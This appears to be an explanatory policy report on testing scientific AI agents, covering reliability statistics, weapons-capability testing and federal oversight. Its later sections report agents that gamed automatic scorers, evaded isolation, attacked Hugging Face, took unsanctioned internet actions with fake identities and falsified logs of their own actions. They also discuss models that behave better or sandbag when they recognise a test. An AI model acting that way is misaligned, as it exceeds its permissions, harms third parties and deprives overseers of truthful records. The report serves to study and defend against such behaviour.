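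Good calibration is not enough. A model that gave every answer 72% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but its confidence scores would not help a scientist decide which answers to double-check. Testers measure how useful the scores are for this with the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

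Cappello and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each chemistry question several times and treated agreement between the answers as a sign of confidence. Agreement was not much help in telling right answers from wrong ones when the models predicted the properties of molecules (AUC 0.55 to 0.77). It worked better for the products of reactions (AUC 0.86 to 0.99), even though the models often got the products wrong. Performance also generally fell when the researchers wrote the same molecule in a different notation, which should make no difference to a chemist.

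### Testing the alloy agent

For the alloy agent, the laboratory might begin with 300 private questions on nickel alloys, written by one group of scientists and checked by another (all numbers here are illustrative). A language model that did badly would not be worth testing further. Experts could then grade 30 of the agent's research plans, mixed with plans by human colleagues, without knowing who wrote which. The agent could also repeat old alloy projects without having seen the measured strengths of the alloys. The testers might mislabel one entry in the materials database to see whether the agent notices.

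During these runs, a program would check that each recipe adds up to 100% and uses only the six approved elements. A second simulation code would recalculate some of the strengths. If the two codes gave very different results, a scientist could look for a wrong input before anyone used the furnace.

The laboratory would then make 40 alloys. Making the 40 that the agent recommends most strongly would not show how well it predicts strength in general. Making 40 random ones would also be misleading, because an agent that searches thousands of candidates for the highest predicted strength tends to pick alloys whose strength it has overestimated. Its error ranges may therefore be accurate for typical alloys but too optimistic for the ones it recommends.

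The laboratory should make some of the random alloys and some of the agent's favourites. Suppose the measured strength falls within the stated range for 19 of 20 random alloys (95%) but only 14 of 20 favourites (70%). The result for the favourites matters more for approval, because those are the alloys the robotic laboratory would make, and 70% is well short of the claimed 90%. Testing only 20 alloys leaves a wide margin of error, but an agent that met the 90% claim would be unlikely to score this low by chance.

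The agent's developers could widen its error ranges for recommended alloys and test them on a new batch. However, the claim allows a range of at most 15% either side of the prediction. The laboratory would have to reject the claim if wider ranges were needed to contain 90% of the measurements. The laboratory could still approve the agent for a more modest use, such as suggesting alloys to try without predicting their strength, if its suggestions were better than those from a simple search with the same budget.

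## Measuring reliability over repeated and long runs

The alloy agent's reliability claim is that it completes the whole workflow without a serious undetected error in at least 95% of runs when scientists repeat a request. An agent whose strength predictions are usually correct could still fall short, for instance by submitting the wrong input file in one run out of ten. A laboratory can check the claim only by running requests many times, so it has to work out how many runs are enough.

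### What an average score leaves out

Average accuracy is the share of runs that succeed. A laboratory also needs to know how consistent the agent is when given the same request repeatedly, how robust it is to changes in wording or tools, and how often a run goes badly wrong.

Two agents with the same 80% score can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose agent A solves the same four-fifths of requests every time, so five runs in a row all succeed on 80% of requests. If agent B instead solves each request four times out of five, all five runs succeed on only 33% (0.8<sup>5</sup>). However, at least one of agent B's five runs will be right on almost every request (1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 99.97%). This is an advantage for a coding problem if an automatic test can pick out the run that worked, but picking it out for an alloy could take weeks of furnace time.

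Testers also need a strict definition of success. Under the measure in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a set of repeated trials passes only if every trial succeeds, leaves stored data in the correct state and has no side effects. An agent that found a good alloy but overwrote a colleague's results would fail. According to the same review, most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A small test will therefore usually miss the catastrophic ones.

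### How consistent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured these properties separately for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

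Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and data formats the tools used. A language model then searched the τ-bench records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. Over five runs, five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because users can learn not to give the agent that task. Five runs are too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with an even chance of success on each run would average 0.2, although its true score is 0.

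Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. The alloy agent could therefore exceed its 2,000 node-hour allowance on a request that had used far fewer node-hours the day before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

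Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. A laboratory should therefore test its agent with requests worded by different scientists.

The newest models broke the rules least often, and severe violations were rare. The safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs therefore gets 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages cannot hide rare disasters. A laboratory should also count severe failures separately, because ruining a furnace is worse than mislabelling four files.

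The study covers only two benchmarks, neither of which resembles running simulations on a supercomputer, and the researchers tried only one software set-up on each. Where they could, they also chose the setting that makes a model's output least random, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Their method should transfer to laboratory work better than their numerical results. A more basic objection is that sufficiently accurate agents would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that is always right would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

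### The margin of error on a score

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 independent questions correctly, a score of 80%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The usual estimate of this variation is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points, so the model's accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 questions.

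The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If a tester asks 40 questions five times each and the model always repeats its answer to each question, the 200 answers give no more information than 40 would, and the margin is 12.4 points. If *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question, the 200 answers give as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 4*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 67 answers, and the margin is 9.6 points. Asking ten rewordings of one question raises the same problem.

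NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and develops testing guidance, helped write NIST AI 800-3, a publication on these statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which announced it in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the tester might have picked different questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A laboratory that wants to know how an agent will handle future requests needs the generalized figure.

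Repeating each question still gives a more precise estimate for that question and shows how much the answers vary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a generalized linear mixed model to separate this variation from the differences between questions. This statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. On results from 22 language models, it usually gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions.

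The separation can reveal differences that the average does not. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. According to NIST, they were more consistent on individual penguin problems, but their success varied more from one penguin problem to another. When failures are more concentrated in certain problems, a laboratory could find those problems and avoid giving them to the model, which would be harder to do if the model might fail on any problem.

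Guidance for agents is less developed. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of a companion document, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. The draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, and its practices are voluntary (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University researchers responded with their findings on reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to NIST's draft and to Rabanser and colleagues, among others.

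### What a series of successes proves

The margin formula doesn't work when a system makes no mistakes. It would give a score of 200 out of 200 a margin of zero, implying that the system can never fail. Testers instead calculate the highest failure rate at which a perfect score would not be surprising.

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a failure rate of *p* at 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

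(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the number of clean runs needed is about 3/*p*. After *n* runs without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 3/*n*. The table also shows the total the tests would use if every run of the alloy agent used its full, illustrative allowance.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Approximation, 3/*p* | Node-hours at 2,000 a run |
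|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 60 | 118,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | 598,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 5,990,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 59,912,000 |

The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would complete 299 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is good enough. By the same formula, five successes on one task rule out only failure rates above 45% for that task.

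The alloy agent's claim allows serious undetected errors in 5% of runs, so 59 clean runs would support it at 95% confidence. But an agent that makes such errors in 2% of runs, well within the target, would complete 59 clean runs only 30% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. Allowing up to two failures in 124 runs gives the same confidence, and the same agent would pass 55% of the time. The laboratory must choose the number of runs and permitted failures before it starts. If it could keep adding runs until the agent passed, it would approve bad agents too often.

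The claim concerns errors that the agent and its ordinary checks have missed, so testers would also need to look for them by opening the input files and repeating some of the calculations. For 124 runs, this work could well cost more than the computing.

### How errors add up over a long run

Suppose the alloy agent takes 50 steps to get from a request to a recipe, and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single error spoils the run, about 60% of runs (0.99<sup>50</sup>) will succeed. For 95% of runs to succeed, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time (0.95<sup>1/50</sup>). So an agent that looks nearly perfect on single steps may have to make about a tenth as many mistakes before it is reliable over a whole project.

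Runs succeed much more often if the agent can recover from errors. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the harmful error rate falls to 0.5% a step and 78% of runs succeed. If it repairs nine-tenths, 95% succeed. Designers may find this easier than making the language model ten times more accurate, since ordinary software can reject a recipe whose proportions do not add up to 100% or restart a simulation that has crashed. The gain is smaller if the agent sometimes introduces an error by trying to repair a step that was right.

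The steps are also not independent. An agent that picks the wrong crystal structure may get the next four steps wrong too. If errors always come in groups of five and an average of 1% of steps are wrong, a new group starts at only about 0.2% of steps, and about 90% of runs contain no error. The runs that do go wrong contain more errors, which may look consistent with one another. The error rate may also rise as the run gets longer. With 1% errors in the first 25 steps and 3% in the last 25, only 36% of runs would succeed, and a test that stopped halfway would miss the increase.

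*Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured how success varies with task length, using ten models and 23,392 runs. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Long tasks were about four times as long, so if errors were independent, it would have succeeded on about 33% of them (0.758<sup>4</sup>), but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in a mistake once they have made it.

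The formula already assumes that agents never repair an error, so persistence cannot be the whole explanation. The long tasks may have had harder steps, or the error rate may have risen along the way. The pattern also varied between models. The same formula applied to the ten-model average gives roughly 34% for long tasks, well below the 50.5% observed, and three models still succeeded on at least 79% of very long tasks. A laboratory can't reliably predict the result of a long run from short ones, so at least some of its tests need to be full length.

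### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures task length on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long a human expert needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

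In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Few laboratories would accept an agent that fails half the time. The table shows how quickly the maximum task length falls as the required success rate rises. It assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours and that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. This relationship is illustrative and does not come from METR's measurements.

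| Required success rate | Odds of success | Longest task (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

On this curve, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two days would meet the alloy agent's 95% target only on tasks that take under an hour. The steeper the curve, the smaller the differences. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the others, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

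A two-hour horizon also does not mean that every two-hour task has an even chance of success. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take experts 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated tests could help a laboratory sort its own tasks into these groups.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from skilled contractors who were new to each task, so those times probably overestimate how long an expert in the job would need. These results therefore don't show that Claude Mythos Preview can do 16 hours of alloy research.

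METR's paper and the Princeton study seem to disagree about progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Rabanser and colleagues see only small gains in reliability. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "reliability" means. An agent that completes more long tasks is more reliable in METR's sense, but it could still fail unpredictably on the harder tasks it has just begun to solve, and the consistency score measures that unpredictability.

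### Shared errors and changed use

The formula for clean runs assumes that each run is an independent sample of the agent's future work. Runs of one model are not independent, because they share the model's errors. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain heat treatment strengthens every nickel alloy, all twelve scientists on the project will get the same mistake. Three hundred runs on 30 requests show how the agent handles those 30, but give little evidence about a request that would have exposed the error. To support a claim about future requests, the laboratory should spend most of its budget on different requests and repeat only some of them to measure consistency.

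A correctly calculated failure rate can become wrong when the agent's use changes. Suppose the agent fails in 1% of runs on familiar alloys and 20% on unusual ones. If one request in ten is for an unusual alloy, the overall failure rate is 2.9%, well within the target. If the scientists come to trust the agent and half of their requests are for unusual alloys, the rate rises to 10.5%, even though the agent is the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

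Testers can report a separate failure rate for each kind of request. The laboratory can then recalculate the overall rate when the mix of requests changes, or restrict the approval to the kinds that passed. This takes more runs, because 59 clean runs on familiar alloys don't show how reliably the system handles unusual ones.

### Why testing cannot establish very rare failures

Some failures would be too serious to accept even once in 1,000 runs. A laboratory would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 overheats a furnace, which would take more than 570 years at ten runs a week.

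*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined this problem for aircraft software required to fail no more than once in a billion 10-hour flights. A single copy would have to run for 1.14 million years on average before it failed once, and 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because the most frequent bugs show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find.

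Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure. The observer's probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is then *t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer would give the system a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Confidence that it would run for a million hours would have to come almost entirely from what the observer believed beforehand.

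A developer's good record could justify some prior belief that its next system will be reliable, but not much. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far below the confidence needed when the concern is a rare catastrophe.

Computers have become much cheaper since then, and a laboratory might run 300,000 trials with a simulated furnace. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this extends what testing can show. The doubt is then about whether the test equipment is realistic and whether each answer is judged correctly. For the alloy agent, a simulated furnace might not include a loose sensor or a sticking relay. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system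 and on what evidence people can practically collect.

Another idea is to have several systems vote. If three programs each independently fail on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that this figure depends entirely on independence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models trained on the same scientific papers might be even more alike. A vote among three models may well catch some errors, but the laboratory should not multiply their failure rates to estimate how often the vote will fail.

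### Independent checks, restricted permissions and conservative limits

The practical solution is to arrange the work so that no complex system has to be extraordinarily reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

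The alloy agent's furnace has a controller that should cut the power if the agent requests a dangerous temperature. Suppose, for illustration, that 299 clean runs show that the agent makes such a request in fewer than 1 run in 100, and 2,995 trials show that the controller fails to cut the power in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the furnace overheats in fewer than 1 run in 100,000. Because each test gives 95% confidence, the laboratory can have only 90% confidence in the combined figure. The controller would be far easier to test than the agent, because its tests need no supercomputer and each has an obvious right answer.

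The laboratory must separately justify treating the agent's and controller's failures as independent. If the agent can change the controller's settings, or both rely on the same faulty thermometer, they may fail together. Without independence, the laboratory can claim only the smaller of the two rates, 1 in 1,000. Separate sensors, power supplies and software would strengthen the case for independence. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems with few interacting parts whose failures are simple to model, so that engineers can analyse them at all.

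A human reviewer is also a check, but one whose reliability is harder to measure. The laboratory could add recipes with known faults to the queue without telling the reviewer, then count how many the reviewer catches. It should use subtle faults as well as obvious ones, since a recipe that misled the agent may mislead a scientist for the same reason.

Restricting an agent's permissions can prevent a failure entirely. If the operating system stops an agent from deleting files outside its project folder, the laboratory does not need to measure how often the agent would try. It does have to show that the restriction works, but that is easier than predicting everything a language model might do.

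Conservative limits leave room for errors that nobody has predicted. If the furnace can withstand 1,700 °C, cutting the power at 1,600 °C allows for a sensor that reads somewhat low. Limiting the sample size and which elements can be used reduces the damage when everything else fails. None of these limits helps when a recipe stays within all of them but its predicted strength is wrong.

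## Testing for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised actions

The alloy agent's hazard claim is that dangerous recipes and actions outside its permissions are rare, and that the surrounding checks stop them before they cause harm. The claim covers both harmful requests that the agent fulfils and harmful actions that nobody requested. Testing for one reveals little about the other, because an agent that knows nothing about weapons could still delete a colleague's data, and an agent that follows every instruction would be dangerous if its user had bad intentions.

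### Who tests for weapons and cyber capability

Federal testing of what users could do with a model focuses on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. Several agencies divide the work, largely by expertise.

NNSA and the weapons laboratories are the natural testers for nuclear capability, because their staff know which facts would help someone build a weapon, and many of those facts are classified. Anthropic disclosed in November 2024 that NNSA had been testing a Claude model in a classified setting. By then, DOE was asking the public for advice on its "ongoing" red-teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024), a reply from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, set out how DOE should run such tests.

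CAISI tests commercial models for a wider range of dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the results. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor also set up a task force, known as TRAINS, so that specialists from different agencies could test the same models. Its members included DOE, ten of the national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA).

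CAISI is small for this job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the findings to suit AI companies, while others expect the connection to bring CAISI more attention and money. More immediately, a laboratory cannot use test results it never sees. The agreement that NIST and DOE's Office of Science signed in August on AI work for the Genesis Mission could give the laboratories a way to obtain them.

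CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The NSA, the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, has the leading role in testing cyber capability, which it received under Executive Order 14409.

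### Measuring how much a model helps

A model that answers a dangerous question correctly adds little danger if a search engine gives the same answer. Testers therefore compare how people perform with and without the model. In a controlled trial, they randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give everyone the same harmless task that needs skills similar to those for the dangerous one, and let only one group use the model. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the *uplift*.

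Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model (20%) and 20 of 50 succeed with it (40%). The uplift is 20 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about 17.5 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be from 2.5 to 37.5 points. If both groups had scored 20%, the margin would still have been about 16 points, so a developer who finds "no significant uplift" in a trial of this size has not shown that the model is harmless.

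The result also depends on the baseline. If five successive models each add 6 points, a developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will find a small increase every time, even though people using the fifth model score 30 points higher than people with no AI. Testers should report both comparisons.

Uplift trials with novices suit general language models, where the main worry is that a beginner could get knowledge experts already have. Hanke and colleagues think models trained on biological data probably need different tests, because these models might give experts abilities nobody has had before. A DOE model trained on unpublished laboratory data could raise the same concern, and most of its users would be experts.

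Someone also has to judge whether the model's dangerous answers would work, which non-experts usually cannot do, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Hanke and colleagues therefore want specialists to help choose the tests and assess the answers, though specialists are few and their time is expensive. They should test the model both with its refusals switched off and with them on. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but the model may still be able to give the answer.

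Some of this testing has to be secret, because the questions and answers could guide an attacker, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to do badly on them. But secrecy also limits how many people can check the tests. A classified benchmark could have grading errors like those in the physics benchmark CritPt, and nobody outside the agency would find them. Hanke and colleagues oppose confirming a pandemic-level capability by experiment, and recommend harmless substitutes.

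According to Hanke and colleagues, DOE should set its risk thresholds before testing and decide then what it will do if a model crosses one. The response could range from screening users to stopping development. If it sets the thresholds later, officials who have spent years on a model may be tempted to choose thresholds that the model doesn't cross.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its testing provisions cover only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside them.

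The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for AI developers. The process measures how good models are at advanced cyber tasks and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the President's science adviser and other officials.

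Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

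The Congressional Research Service says that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes outside assessors.

It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". An article in Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress. Both may be right, since companies can feel pressured even when they have no legal obligation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has already required Anthropic to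 suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers may consider this when the government invites them to take part.

### Whether the order covers government-sponsored models

The order refers only to "AI developers". It does not mention DOE or models that the government pays for or helps to build, so it contains no exemption for them. On a plain reading, Arcee could submit Genesis-Science-1 for review and Argonne could submit AuroraGPT, but neither has to. AuroraGPT is probably too small to qualify, but Genesis-Science-1 might, because it is planned to be far larger and to run software tools.

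DOE's own part in Genesis-Science-1 does not replace this review, because scientists who check a model's chemistry are not measuring its ability to hack. DOE could make the review compulsory by writing it into its agreement with Arcee. The agreement would also have to settle the timing. If the outside applicants who get early access to the model count as trusted partners, the government should have its 30 days before they receive it.

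NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of the same week, does name the Secretary of Energy among the officials it directs to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. This gives DOE a reason to take part in tests, but the Congressional Research Service does not describe any duty for DOE to submit its own models.

A developer cannot read the framework to find out more. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House announced it had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same on 13 October and said the public did not know which models it covers. The White House does not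 appear to have published it since.

The secrecy is a particular problem for open-weight models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview that some large companies received. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. This seems a sensible compromise, because an attacker would learn much less from the screen than from the test questions.

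### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

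Many of the agents had received tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and they began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and apparently had no interest in harming the company. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records investigators examined contained small falsifications.

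The exact numbers are less certain than the main events. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 1,000 very long records to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The agents that communicated were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

### AISI's 122 runs

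The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own later that month. It had run a cybersecurity challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

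In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

By these figures, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. A laboratory should not expect the same rates from its own agents, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts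 that an earlier agent had left behind.

The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Agents have also caused trouble during ordinary research. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found that agents had used aggressive techniques to collect public data from government websites, including a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education site. They found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports OpenAI's explanation that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine, such as reading web pages to answer questions. But in one case, its agents had used login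 details they found online to reach public Census Bureau data. The consequences were much milder than at Hugging Face, but the tasks were closer to what a laboratory might give an agent.

### What the incidents imply for a laboratory

Impossible tasks contributed to both July incidents, and a research laboratory cannot avoid such tasks. A scientist might ask for an alloy that is 20% stronger when nobody knows whether one exists. An agent that treats failure as unacceptable might invent a result, alter a simulation or look for help on systems it has no permission to use. Testers should therefore include requests they know are impossible and check whether the agent reports failure honestly.

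Testing agents one at a time is also not enough if the laboratory will run many of them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack together achieved things that none could have managed alone. If an agent started a scheme of this kind in 1 run in 1,000, a test of 100 separate runs would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999<sup>100</sup>). A laboratory that launched 5,000 runs a year would expect about five such schemes, and other agents might join in if they could communicate through a shared folder or service. At least some tests should run as many agents together as the laboratory plans to use.

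An agent that controls laboratory equipment could also do irreversible damage, such as injuring a technician, whereas staff can restore an altered database from a backup. AISI discovered its problem after three days, which would be too late for an agent that controls a furnace. Monitoring of such equipment has to be fast enough to block an action before it happens. Testers also need records that the agent cannot change, or they might approve the agent based on a falsified account.

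AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits. This is a reason to test an agent and its restrictions separately. One test would count how often the agent tries to exceed its permissions, and the other would assume that it tries and measure how often the restrictions stop it.

Federal guidance on these incidents is new and voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for cases where agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. For example, the operator should confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work. The White House accord that six large technology companies signed in September also covers unexpected access to computer systems. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and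 to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Arcee and the national laboratories did not sign the accord.

### When a model recognises that it is being tested

A test is good evidence only if the model would behave the same way in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It may also deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous subjects to appear less capable than it is.

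Suppose an agent breaks its rules in a share *r* of runs when it thinks the work is real, and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises a share *q* of tests, testers will see violations in a share (1 − *q*) × *r* of their runs. With *r* = 10% and *q* = 99%, that is 0.1% of runs. The agent would have a 74% chance of completing 300 test runs without a violation. If it did, the laboratory would claim, by the usual formula, a violation rate below 1%, when the real rate is 10%. More runs of the same kind would not correct this error, because the test runs do not represent real work.

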